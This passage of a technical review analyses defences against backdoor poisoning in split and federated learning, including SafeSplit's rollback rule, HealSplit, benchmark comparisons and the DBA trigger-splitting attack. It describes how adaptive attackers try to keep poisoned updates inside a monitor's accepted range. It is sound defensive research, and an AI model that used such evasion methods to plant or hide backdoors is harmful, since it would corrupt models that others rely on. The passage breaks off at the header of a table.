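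Repeating the round without the detected client would not solve the problem. Rieger and colleagues note that an attacker with several clients could have one of them behave honestly the first time and plant the backdoor during the repetition. The server would therefore have to check the repetition too, and if its detector always rejected at least one client, it would repeat the round forever. They conclude that a defence for split learning must be able to accept every model when there is no attack. SafeSplit's own rule doesn't meet this requirement, as the arithmetic below shows, but SafeSplit avoids the endless loop by never repeating a round.

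### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a stored version of the backbone together with the head and tail that belong to it. After each client's turn, and before the next client starts, SafeSplit does the following:

1. The server stores the changed backbone in a window that holds the last $N$ backbones, where $N$ is the number of clients.
2. It gives every backbone in the window a frequency score, which measures how far its low-frequency changes are from those of the others.
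3. It gives every backbone a rotational score, which measures how differently the orientation of its weights changed.
4. A checkpoint passes if it is among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest on both scores.
5. The server goes through the checkpoints from newest to oldest and adopts the first that passes. The next client starts from it.

If the newest checkpoint passes, training continues. Otherwise, the server rolls back to an earlier checkpoint and discards the work of every client that trained after it. SafeSplit doesn't ban clients, so those whose work was discarded get another turn in the next round. This protects honest clients from permanent exclusion, but it also lets malicious clients try again.

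Clients train in a fixed order, so a window of $N$ backbones contains exactly one from each client. The limit of $N/2 - 1$ malicious clients therefore also limits how many backbones in a window can come from attackers. If some clients dropped out or the order were random, a window could contain two backbones from the same attacker, and having mostly honest clients would no longer guarantee that most backbones in the window are honest.

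The server never holds the heads and tails. Each client signs its own head and tail and passes them to the next client, along with those of earlier clients. After a rollback, the server tells the next client which pair to use. The signature proves which client produced a head or tail, but not that it is free of backdoors.

This takes modest storage for small networks. At four bytes per weight, ten ResNet-18 backbones take about 450 megabytes on the server, and ten pairs of heads and tails take less than one megabyte on a client. VGG11 has a much larger tail, so its ten pairs would take about 170 megabytes, a burden for the phones and other weak devices that split learning is meant to help.

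### The frequency score

The frequency score uses the discrete cosine transform, as FreqFed does, but applies it to changes in the backbone instead of complete weights. If $B_i$ is the backbone after turn $i$, the server computes

$$S_i = \text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_i - B_{i-1}), \qquad E_i = \sum_{j \in M_i} \lVert S_i - S_j \rVert$$

Here $M_i$ contains the $N/2+1$ backbones whose changes are nearest to those of backbone $i$. Rieger and colleagues leave out the more distant ones so that an attacker can't raise an honest client's score by having an accomplice send an extreme update. Krum ignores distant updates for a similar reason. Unlike FreqFed's cosine distance, this distance also depends on the size of the changes, so a client with more data or a higher learning rate may stand out.

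Like FreqFed, SafeSplit analyses low frequencies because training changes these first and changes the high ones only as the model converges. Teaching the model a contradictory behaviour should therefore require a large change in the low frequencies, even when ordinary training no longer changes them much.

The formula for $S_i$ has a problem after a rollback, because the next client doesn't start from $B_{i-1}$, the previous backbone in the window. Suppose a malicious client moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.90 and the server rolls it back to 0.50. The next client is honest and moves the weight to 0.52. Its update is +0.02, but the formula gives 0.52 − 0.90 = −0.38, which is close to the malicious update with the opposite sign.

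If the software follows the formula literally, an honest client who trains right after a rejected one will tend to look suspicious. Subtracting the backbone that the client actually started from would avoid this. Rieger and colleagues may well have done this in their experiments, since they describe $S_i$ as coming from the backbone's "update".

### The rotational distance

The second score is meant to depend on the direction in which the weights move, not the distance. Clients in U-shaped split learning control settings such as the learning rate and the loss function, so the direction of a change is a better indicator of its purpose than the size.

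Published descriptions of this score disagree. The paper that Rieger and colleagues presented in 2025 at NDSS, a security conference, defines the angle between two successive backbones:

$$\theta(t) = \arccos\left(\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t \rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

Shabbir and colleagues repeat this formula in their survey of split learning. A corrected version of the SafeSplit paper still has it in the main text, but adds an appendix that defines the angle differently, using the arctangent. Rieger and colleagues' conference slides show the same steps as the appendix, so these are probably what the experiments used:

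1. The server arranges the backbone's weights as a matrix and calculates the mean of each row and each column.
2. It multiplies the weights by the row means to get one set of numbers, $B_t^x$, and by the column means to get another, $B_t^y$.
3. It treats each pair of numbers as a point on a plane and computes the angle between that point and the horizontal axis: $\theta(t) = \arctan(B_t^x, B_t^y)$.
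4. It subtracts the angle in the previous backbone: $\omega(t) = \theta(t) - \theta(t-1)$.
5. It divides by a full turn to get the rotational frequency: $RD = \omega(t)/2\pi$.
6. It adds up the absolute differences between this value and those of the $N/2+1$ nearest backbones. The sum is the rotational score.

The fifth step only converts degrees to turns, so a rotation from 50° to 53.6° becomes 0.01 of a turn. This doesn't affect the clients' ranking, because every client's result is divided by the same number, 360.

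The choice of formula matters more because it changes what $\omega(t)$ measures. With the arctangent, $\theta(t)$ describes a single backbone, so $\omega(t)$ is how far the backbone rotated during the last turn of training. With the arccosine, $\theta(t)$ is already the angle between two backbones, so $\omega(t)$ is the change in that angle. If one client rotated the backbone by 2° and the next rotated it by 2° in a different direction, the arccosine version would give the second client an $\omega$ of zero.

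### What the angle depends on

The appendix doesn't specify how the server multiplies the matrix by the means. Multiplying a matrix by a vector normally gives a vector, but the appendix describes the result as two matrices, so the multiplication is probably element by element. What follows is an inference from that reading.

Let $w_{rc}$ be the weight in row $r$ and column $c$, $a_r$ the mean of its row and $b_c$ the mean of its column. If the row means give the horizontal coordinate, then

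$$x_{rc} = w_{rc}\,a_r, \qquad y_{rc} = w_{rc}\,b_c, \qquad \frac{y_{rc}}{x_{rc}} = \frac{b_c}{a_r}$$

The weight's magnitude cancels out, so the weight affects the angle only through the two means and through its sign, which can turn the angle by 180°. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 angles, but 200 means and the weights' signs determine them all.

For example, take this matrix before and after a turn of training:

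$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.10 \\ 0.30 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have row means of 0.3 and 0.2 and column means of 0.4 and 0.1. The top left weight therefore has an angle of $\arctan(0.4/0.3) = 53.1°$ in both, and the other three angles also stay the same. The rotational distance is zero even though every weight has changed.

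The angle can also change sharply when the weights change only slightly. Positive and negative weights largely cancel, so the mean of a long row is often close to zero. If a column mean is 0.002 and a row mean goes from 0.001 to −0.001, the angle for a positive weight jumps from 63° to 117°. Rieger and colleagues describe the metric as resistant to small random disturbances. Averaging over many weights reduces random variation, but dividing by a mean close to zero can magnify what remains.

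The metric could still work. In a typical layout, each row holds the weights that feed one neuron, so a backdoor that relies on a few neurons could shift the means of their rows. But the metric seems to measure something much narrower than the overall direction of training, and the frequency score has to detect any backdoors that the metric misses.

### At least four of ten checkpoints always fail

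With ten clients, a checkpoint passes if it is among the six lowest on both scores. Two sets of six checkpoints out of ten must share at least two (6 + 6 − 10 = 2) and can share at most six. So two to six checkpoints pass and four to eight fail, whether or not any client is malicious.

The table shows a possible window in which clients 4 and 9 are malicious. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Checkpoint, oldest to newest | Client | Frequency rank | Rotational rank | Result |
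|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 3 | 5 | Passes |
| 2 | Honest | 7 | 2 | Fails |
| 3 | Honest | 1 | 6 | Passes |
| 4 | Malicious | 10 | 9 | Fails |
| 5 | Honest | 5 | 8 | Fails |
| 6 | Honest | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| 7 | Honest | 6 | 3 | Passes |
| 8 | Honest | 4 | 7 | Fails |
| 9 | Malicious | 9 | 10 | Fails |
| 10 | Honest | 8 | 4 | Fails |

Both scores rank the two malicious clients last, but four honest checkpoints also fail. The newest checkpoint that passes is number 7, so the next client starts from there, and the model loses the work of two honest clients and one malicious client.

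The rule guarantees that the server can always find a checkpoint to return to, since at least two pass in every full window. It is designed for the largest attack that Rieger and colleagues allow. With four malicious clients and perfect scores, only the six honest checkpoints would pass. With fewer attackers, the rule still fails at least four checkpoints, so some honest ones must fail. In a window with two attackers, for example, at least two of the eight honest checkpoints fail, however good the scores are.

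This conflicts with Rieger and colleagues' own requirement that a defence can accept all models when there is no attack. They also write that an honest client's score exceeds the limit "only occasionally". A rule based on ranks can't accept every model, because some client is always in the bottom four. A rule based on distance, such as rejecting a checkpoint only if its score is far above the median, could accept them all.

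Training continues normally if the newest checkpoint passes, so an honest client's work is lost only when that checkpoint fails. If there is no attack and every checkpoint is equally likely to get any rank, the newest passes 60% of the time when the two scores always agree and 36% of the time when they are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the server would roll back after 40–64% of turns.

SafeSplit reduced accuracy less than those figures might suggest. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds from random weights, without attackers. Main-task accuracy reached 69.3% without SafeSplit and 66.6% with it, a loss of 2.7 percentage points. Fifty rounds with ten clients make 500 turns, so if the server discarded half of them, the model would still learn from about 250. Each client also drew 80% of its data from all classes, so other clients could replace most of what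 the model lost. That would be harder if only one client held examples of a rare disease and the server discarded its turns.

### A missed backdoor is inherited

Both scores measure changes between backbones, so they can't reveal a backdoor that is already there. Suppose a malicious client's checkpoint passes and the next client, who is honest, starts from it. The second client's changes look normal because its training is normal, but its backbone still contains whatever is left of the backdoor. If the first checkpoint later fails because its rank has changed, the server doesn't automatically discard the second, because the rule scores each checkpoint without considering which earlier one it came from.

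The best chance of stopping a backdoor is therefore right after the malicious client's turn. This check is weak at the beginning of training. If the server compares checkpoints before the window is full and still accepts the six lowest, the first six clients will all pass automatically, because there are at most six checkpoints to choose from. The published algorithm has no rule for handling these turns.

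### How well SafeSplit worked

Rieger and colleagues used ten clients, two of them malicious, except when they were varying these settings. The semantic trigger was again the striped background behind cars, and the pixel trigger was a red or white rectangle. The client data were uneven, except on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, SafeSplit |
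|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST (digits), pixel | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| FMNIST (clothing), pixel | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, pixel | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB, pixel | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit kept attack success below 5% in every test. The GTSRB result is less convincing than the others because the attack succeeded only 30% of the time without a defence. Accuracy seems to vary between runs, since SafeSplit's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.7% with one trigger and 66.4% with the other. Differences of two or three points, including the measured loss of accuracy from using SafeSplit when there is no attack, may therefore be partly due to chance.

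The 0.3% for the pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly low. Elsewhere in the paper, Rieger and colleagues put the rectangle on test images, and a clean model labelled 946 of them as birds, an attack success rate of 10.5%. They attribute this to the model's mistakes and to the rectangle covering part of the picture. But a model protected by SafeSplit was no more accurate than a clean one, so it should have made similar mistakes. A different trigger position or a different set of test images might explain the gap.

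SafeSplit also eliminated the semantic backdoor when the data were more uneven or completely even, and with 5 to 20 clients of whom a fifth were malicious. It did so in four kinds of network, including VGG11, although the server has access to only 69% of that network's weights. Attack success in VGG11 fell from 76.7% to 0%, but main-task accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 47.6% when there was neither an attack nor a defence. In ResNet-18, moving the cuts so that the backbone had only two of the network's four main blocks did not change the result.

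### Comparison with adapted federated defences

Rieger and colleagues compared SafeSplit with three defences from federated learning on CIFAR-10, using more uneven data than in the main tests. To suit split learning, they adapted Krum to compare the distances between successive changes to the backbone, and gave FreqFed SafeSplit's window and rollback. Differential privacy, here clipping and noise, needed no adaptation. Only SafeSplit reduced attack success to zero. Krum and FreqFed kept main-task accuracy at a comparable level, but differential privacy did not.

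The FreqFed result is the most informative because this version, like SafeSplit, used low frequencies and could return to an earlier checkpoint. Rollback and a frequency test were evidently not enough. SafeSplit's rotational score might explain the result, but so might other differences between the methods. FreqFed clusters models by cosine distance, whereas SafeSplit ranks them by Euclidean distance and always fails at least four.

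Rieger and colleagues plotted SafeSplit's two scores for honest and malicious clients. With evenly divided data, there was a clear gap between the two groups. With uneven data, a malicious client that looked normal on one score could still fail on the other. This supports using both scores, but they didn't test SafeSplit with one score switched off, so we don't know how much attack success each would prevent by itself.

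All of these results come from SafeSplit's own developers. The descriptions of the rotational distance are inconsistent, so another group trying to reproduce the results would have to choose one and might unintentionally test a different detector.

### Late training and running time

The difference between honest and malicious scores is largest while the model is still learning and shrinks as its accuracy levels off. Rieger and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training when accuracy converges. This advice is sensible for an operator who trains a model once, but it doesn't help one who keeps training on new data.

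It also fits poorly with the reason for looking at low frequencies. If honest training mostly changes high frequencies late on, a backdoor's low-frequency changes should stand out more at that stage, not less. One possible explanation is that a backdoor already partly in the model needs only small changes, as in Bilgin's federated experiments. A ranking rule becomes unreliable when the gap closes. It still rejects at least four checkpoints out of ten, but if the scores no longer separate malicious checkpoints from honest ones, it rejects them at random. Under the same assumptions as before, a malicious checkpoint would then pass 36–60% of the time.

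Rieger and colleagues also timed SafeSplit with 5 to 30 clients, over 50 rounds for each number of clients. They left out the first round, when some clients had not yet supplied a model. The time per check grew in proportion to the number of clients, mainly because the server has to transform every backbone in the window. Their Python implementation ran nothing in parallel, so it could be made considerably faster.

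But the next client has to wait for each check to finish. Doubling the number of clients doubles the number of checks per round and roughly doubles the time each one takes, so the total delay per round roughly quadruples. The server could avoid much of this delay by saving the transformed backbones and processing only the new one after each turn.

### When clients train in parallel

In federated split learning, clients train in parallel from shared weights, as in federated learning, so one client's poisoned update doesn't reach the others within the same round. But neither the main server nor the fed server receives a client's whole contribution.

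Xie and Lyu (2026), in *HealSplit*, argue that federated detectors work badly in this arrangement because they assume access to complete updates. Their defence examines embeddings instead of weights, as do Dou and colleagues' SecureSplit and *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), which are for vertical split learning. HealSplit tries to repair poisoned examples as well as find them:

1. The main server builds a graph in which it links two embeddings if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. Closer embeddings get stronger links.
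2. It gives each embedding a score based on PageRank, a method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Scores spread along the links, and the server marks embeddings with unusually low scores as poisoned.
3. It trains a generator on the remaining embeddings to produce substitutes for the poisoned ones.
4. A separate network checks the substitutes, and the server uses only those that this network assigns to the right class with high confidence.

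The graph is useful because, in Xie and Lyu's observations, poisoned examples resemble each other and form a dense cluster with few links to honest ones. But an honest clinic with an unusual group of patients might produce the same pattern, and HealSplit would then replace its real cases with artificial ones.

In the main test, ten clients trained on MNIST, and two of them were malicious. The table gives main-task accuracy under different attacks. DnC is a federated defence that looks for outliers along the directions in which updates differ most.

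| What the attackers altered | Plain averaging | FLTrust | DnC | HealSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Images | 10.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% | 96.9% |
| Labels | 79.2% | 55.6% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Weights | 44.7% | 48.7% | 82.2% | 96.0% |
| Embeddings | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| Images and embeddings | 9.2% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 93.9% |
| Labels and embeddings | 64.8% | 32.4% | 75.3% | 93.9% |
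| Weights and embeddings | 68.2% | 11.3% | 78.8% | 92.4% |

HealSplit kept accuracy above 92% under all seven attacks. FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with a trusted one, did worse than plain averaging under four of them. DnC did much better than FLTrust in most cases, so monitoring updates may still be useful in federated split learning, although it was less effective than monitoring embeddings in these tests. The attack that altered only the embeddings did no harm even without a defense, so HealSplit's high accuracy under that attack is not evidence that it works.

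These results provide little evidence about backdoors. Xie and Lyu measured only accuracy, and the attacks they define alter images, labels, embeddings or weights without tying a trigger to a target label. A successful backdoor hardly affects accuracy, so a model could score 97% in this table and still contain one. Their comparison also omits SafeSplit, which assumes that clients take turns.

A weight monitor for federated split learning could use the fact that clients start from the same weights. In SplitFed's first variant, the main server has a separate copy of the later layers for each client, so it could compare the changes to these copies much as a federated server compares updates. The fed server could do the same with the early layers. Each server would have access to only part of the network, as in SafeSplit. A backdoor spread over both parts would be harder to detect unless the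 servers shared their scores for each client, which they could do without exchanging weights or embeddings.

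## How many honest clients are rejected, and how sound are the tests?

Suppose a server receives 100 updates, two of them malicious, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 15%, slightly above FedMAST's average. On average it flags 1.98 malicious updates and 14.7 of the 98 honest ones. That makes about 17 flags, and only 12% of them are right. This percentage is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of updates that are malicious, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

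$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector looks much better when attackers are common:

| Malicious updates in 100 | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 13.5 | 42% |
| 30 | 29.7 | 10.5 | 74% |

Published tests tend to resemble the lower rows. For example, *FL-PBM* (2026) tests its defence with 30% of the selected clients malicious in every round. An operator who expects two malicious updates in 100 would need a false positive rate of about 2% for half the flags to be right. *FedSurrogate* claims a false positive rate below 10% with uneven data, although one of its tests exceeded that. At 10%, 17% of the operator's flags would be right.

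### Skipping an update or banning a client

A detector with a precision of 12% can still protect the model. It lets through about 83 updates, each with only about a one in 4,000 chance of being malicious. If the server skips the flagged updates and lets those clients try again later, it loses 15% of the honest work in each round, which many training runs can tolerate.

Banning clients is different because false flags add up. If the server bans a client at its first flag, and each honest update has an independent 15% chance of being flagged, it will have banned 80% of honest clients by their tenth appearance. Banning a client only after eight flags in ten appearances would remove about one honest client in 115,000 and nearly every malicious one.

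But errors fall more heavily on some honest clients than on others, and that calculation assumes they are random. FedMAST rejected updates trained on five clients' datasets 69% of the time. A client rejected at that rate has a 36% chance of being flagged at least eight times in ten appearances, so even the cautious rule would ban many such clients. These may be the clients whose data is most needed, such as the only clinic that sees a certain disease.

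Overall accuracy can hide the harm done by rejecting honest clients. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, with no attack. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68% because the untouched class also dominated the test set, but the average accuracy per class was 52%. A detector that keeps rejecting the clients who hold a rare class could do similar damage without the operator noticing.

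### Six detectors under one protocol

Most false positive rates come from a detector's own developers, who choose the attacks and settings. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to test many defences under the same conditions. In its tests, attackers control 10% of the clients, and the server samples clients at random, so the number of attackers varies from round to round. The CIFAR-10 tests use 100 clients, ten per round, with the data artificially split unevenly among them. The FEMNIST tests use 3,550 clients, 30 per round, and each client holds one person's handwriting.

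The table gives results for a fixed pixel trigger. Precision and recall cover only rounds with at least one malicious client, and the last column covers rounds without any. RFLBAT is another detector that looks for outlying updates. BackdoorIndicator adds a small task to the shared model and checks how well the clients' models perform it.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 precision | FEMNIST recall | FEMNIST precision | Honest updates rejected, no attackers in round |
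|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 13.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 93.7% | 58.1% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 42.7% | 29.5% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 10.6% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, rounds with an attacker have about 1.5 malicious updates in ten, so a server that rejected clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1%, worse than chance. If the figures are averages over all updates in those rounds, FLAME rejected about four clients per round, almost all honest, and raised the malicious share of the remaining updates from 15% to 23%. This probably explains why the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time with FLAME and 58% with plain averaging.

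BackdoorIndicator caught at least 99% of malicious updates under three of the other attacks on CIFAR-10. But rejecting every update would give a recall of 100%, and BackdoorIndicator rejected 99% of honest updates when there was no attacker.

Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, but they gave it the number of updates to reject in each round. Its false positive rate is therefore zero when no client is malicious, and its precision always equals its recall. No real server has this number. Even with it, Multi-Krum's recall fell to 26% on FEMNIST, and to 2% against a backdoor that uses rare inputs as its trigger.

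FLDetector had exactly the same recall and precision under all five attacks on CIFAR-10. It would get those figures if it removed the same five clients every time, including two of the ten attackers, so its decisions may have had little to do with the attacks.

Leaving out rounds without attackers also overstates the precision an operator would see. If the server uses the detector from the opening example and samples ten clients per round from a pool of 100 that includes two attackers, 81% of rounds have no attacker, and every flag in those rounds is false. Precision is 12% over all rounds but 44% over the rounds with an attacker.

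### Uneven data

Uneven data can make a detector miss attackers as well as reject honest clients. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector with an attack that damages the model in general, after slightly altering the clients' images or labels. FLDetector made no errors on MNIST or on clothing images. On FEMNIST it rejected no honest clients but missed every malicious one, although FLDetector's developers had reported catching every attacker on that dataset. Khan and colleagues attribute the misses to the large differences between real writers' updates, which leave room for a malicious update among them.

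*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of even and uneven data. Its benchmark, FLPoison, combines 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 settings, with every client taking part in every round. The table shows attack success averaged over seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, when clients train for several passes per round.

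| Defence | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.9% | 75.7% | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0% | 54.6% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| FLAME | 6.3% | 40.3% | 21.4% | 20.3% |
| FLTrust | 21.0% | 13.8% | 45.7% | 45.1% |

Uneven data made FLAME and Multi-Krum much weaker on MNIST but barely affected them on CIFAR-10. The averages also include attacks that hardly work, which pulls every score down. One of the seven succeeded only about 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 in these settings, averaged over the defences.

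Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't measure false positives, but their accuracy figures suggest that rejecting honest clients harms the main task. When clients took only one training step per round on CIFAR-10, uneven data reduced FLAME's main-task accuracy from 74.6% to 51.6% and Multi-Krum's from 73.7% to 52.0%. Norm clipping, which rejects nobody, reached 74.7% with uneven data, so the loss probably came from rejecting clients rather than from the unevenness alone. However, clipping let far more backdoors through.

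### More clients and more attackers

None of these benchmarks seems to have varied only the number of clients, so its effect on false positives is hard to isolate. Detectors that need a client's history have trouble in very large systems because each client takes part too rarely. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on data from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. That gives 75,000 turns, or about 0.2 per user. FedMAST's drift score needs a client to appear five times, and most of these users would not appear even once. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector unsuitable for such systems and didn't test it there.

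The usual share of attackers is also implausible in large systems. A fifth of these users would be more than 60,000 compromised accounts or devices. In the same experiment, a general attack on accuracy had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. That result offers little reassurance about backdoors, which don't need to reduce accuracy.

FLPoison raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50 on MNIST. Attack success rose by 4 to 37 percentage points, depending on the backdoor, while main-task accuracy barely changed.

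Tests with very similar settings can produce very different results. Like BackFed, *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 clients with ten per round, and equally uneven data. In its tests, FLAME blocked 78% of malicious updates carrying a complete trigger, compared with 11.5% in BackFed. There were fewer attackers than in BackFed, and they poisoned less of each batch, but they made six passes over their data while honest clients made two. The extra training may have made them easier to detect.

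Software errors are another possible cause. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because their first program wrongly passed batch normalisation's running averages through the defences along with the weights. These are averages of the network's activations, which are stored with the weights but aren't trained like them. Dao and colleagues found a mistake in the published code for 3DFed that made DeepSight look worse at detecting attackers than it is. They also found that most attack programs add the trigger after the image has been rescaled, which a real attacker could not do.

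### A standard attack owes its strength to numbers

Many defence papers, including those on FLAME, FreqFed, AlignIns and FedMAST, test against DBA, a distributed backdoor attack that splits a trigger among several clients. DBA is reputed to be stronger and harder to detect than an ordinary backdoor, based on a comparison of four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with one attacker who has the whole trigger. The four attackers also send more poisoned updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger.

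Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from that of splitting the trigger by adding four attackers who all use the complete trigger. In 875 runs, they compared the arrangements using the same clients, data and random selections. Adding attackers increased attack success in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When training could be tuned equally for both arrangements, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

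They also repeated DBA's original set-up, in which attackers act one after another, and then trained for 100 rounds without attackers. Four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger kept 8.5 points more attack success than a single attacker who attacked once, which reproduces the published advantage. But four attackers who used the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more, and a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

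The main result is convincing because it held for every random seed. The evidence about splitting is less settled because each setting had only five seeds, all the triggers were small patches on images, and Lian and colleagues added some of the experiments after seeing the main results. The arrangement of the pieces on the image could also change splitting from a disadvantage to an advantage.

Most tests measure how often the complete trigger succeeds, but the models trained on pieces had also learned to respond to single pieces. Their best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. A defence could therefore lower the complete trigger's success rate and still leave a piece that works.

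Lian and colleagues examined 15 published papers that use DBA, 11 on defences and four on attacks. None tested the pieces separately. Four of the 15, including those on FLAME and FreqFed, didn't report how many clients ran the attack, and eight didn't specify whether attackers joined every round or only when the server selected them.

A detector's recall is still valid, because it measures the share of malicious updates caught, whichever trigger the researcher tries afterwards. A low attack success rate is less reassuring if some malicious updates got through and nobody tested pieces of the trigger separately. That danger is so far mostly theoretical. Lian and colleagues tested three methods for repairing a backdoored model, and no piece of the trigger still worked after the complete trigger had stopped working.

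Stopping DBA is also weaker evidence of a good detector than DBA's reputation suggests. On CIFAR-10, FLAME accepted 17% of the updates trained on pieces of the trigger and 22% of those trained on the complete trigger, so splitting it didn't help the attackers hide. In BackFed, where attackers join at random, DBA succeeded only 0.2% of the time on FEMNIST without any defence, so a detector tested there would have had almost nothing to stop.

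### What a sound test reports

These problems suggest what a test should include before an operator relies on its scores:

- The false positive rate for each client, together with accuracy by client or class. Only 4% of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed evaluated clients separately.
- The number of malicious updates that reached the server in each round, and how many it accepted. A nominal share of attackers doesn't give either number when the server samples clients at random.
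- The attack's success without a defence, and the trigger's success on a clean model. In BackFed, triggers from an attack called IBA worked up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any client had poisoned the model. These triggers exploit features that the model already has, so a weight monitor can't be expected to reduce their success to zero.
- A complete training run without an attack. SafeSplit's loss of 2.7 points came from such a run. Dao and colleagues found much larger losses for some older defences. Accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 27.9% with Robust Learning Rate, which reverses changes to weights when too few clients agree on the direction, and 10.2% with FoolsGold.
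- A cold start, with attackers present from the first round. BackFed gives each defence a trained model and then a further period of training without attackers, 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues also started from clean models. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out the period when a detector knows least about its clients.
- An attacker who knows the detector. Khan and colleagues designed one for FLDetector, again to damage the model in general. With ordinary federated averaging, FLDetector missed every malicious client on MNIST, clothing images and FEMNIST. With one training step per round on MNIST and 20% of clients malicious, it rejected 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that an attacker with full information needed only one to four of 20 clients to defeat individual defences on uneven data, while its own combinations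 of defences withstood eight.
- Attack success after the attackers have left. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, a fixed trigger succeeded just under 60% of the time at the end of the attack with either plain averaging or the coordinate median. It then stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging and for six with the median. Twelve of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed don't report any period without attackers.

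## Can a backdoor stay inside the normal range?

A monitor stops only updates outside the range it accepts. Let $A_t$ be the set of updates that the server would accept in round $t$. A backdoor gets through if some sequence of updates from $A_1, A_2, \dots$ produces it. The server can't shrink these sets very far without rejecting honest updates. To reject at most 5% of them, it has to accept at least 95%, including many from clients with unusual data. Whether a backdoor can evade the monitor therefore depends on whether updates within this range of honest variation can produce one that works.

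A successful attack by an adaptive attacker proves that a backdoor can stay inside the normal range, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Proving that no backdoor can stay inside the range would take theory, and the theory so far covers simpler problems than planting a backdoor in a deep network.

### Attackers who know the detector

Rieger and colleagues tested SafeSplit, which checks the backbone after each client's turn, against attackers who knew the backbone's current weights, which the threat model does not allow. In most of these tests, the malicious clients trained with a penalty for deviating from a reference backbone, measured by SafeSplit's rotational score, its frequency score, both together, or the plain distance between the weights. The attack success rate was 0% in every test.

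Rieger and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which the backdoor pulls the weights away from normal behaviour and the penalty pulls them back, so any compromise leaves either a backdoor that can be detected or no backdoor. Their tests of the frequency score fit this explanation. The backdoor didn't work with a heavy penalty, and SafeSplit detected it with a light one. Penalties in between produced a scrambled model that also looked suspicious. They attribute the scrambling to the cosine transform, because they expect small changes at low frequencies to alter the weights a lot. But the standard transform preserves the overall size of a change, so the cause is unclear.

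The rotational score fits the explanation less well. Without a defence, attack success rose from 51% to 62% as the penalty's share of the training objective rose from 25% to 75%, compared with 59% for an attacker who made no attempt to hide. Lowering the rotational score therefore does not seem to have weakened the attack, and the frequency score presumably revealed the backdoor.

Two other tests leave gaps. Rieger and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data but went no lower than 25%, where the attack still succeeded 85% of the time without a defence. An attacker could probably poison much less data, change the weights less and still succeed. They also tried to confine the backdoor to the tail, which the server can't see. No backdoor formed even without a defence, so SafeSplit had nothing to detect. The network was apparently ResNet-18, whose tail has only 5,130 weights. VGG11, whose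 tail has 4.2 million, would have been a harder test.

In *ZORRO* (2025), the clients of a split-learning system run the detector themselves and prove to each other that they ran it correctly, without revealing their weights. The paper makes no assumption about the share of malicious clients and reports that the defence is robust against attackers who know how it works.

Subramanian and colleagues also ran CovertLayers, their adaptive attack on FedMAST, against other methods in federated learning. Attack success and accuracy in the table are averages over the final 100 rounds.

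| Defence | Attack success | Malicious updates accepted | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
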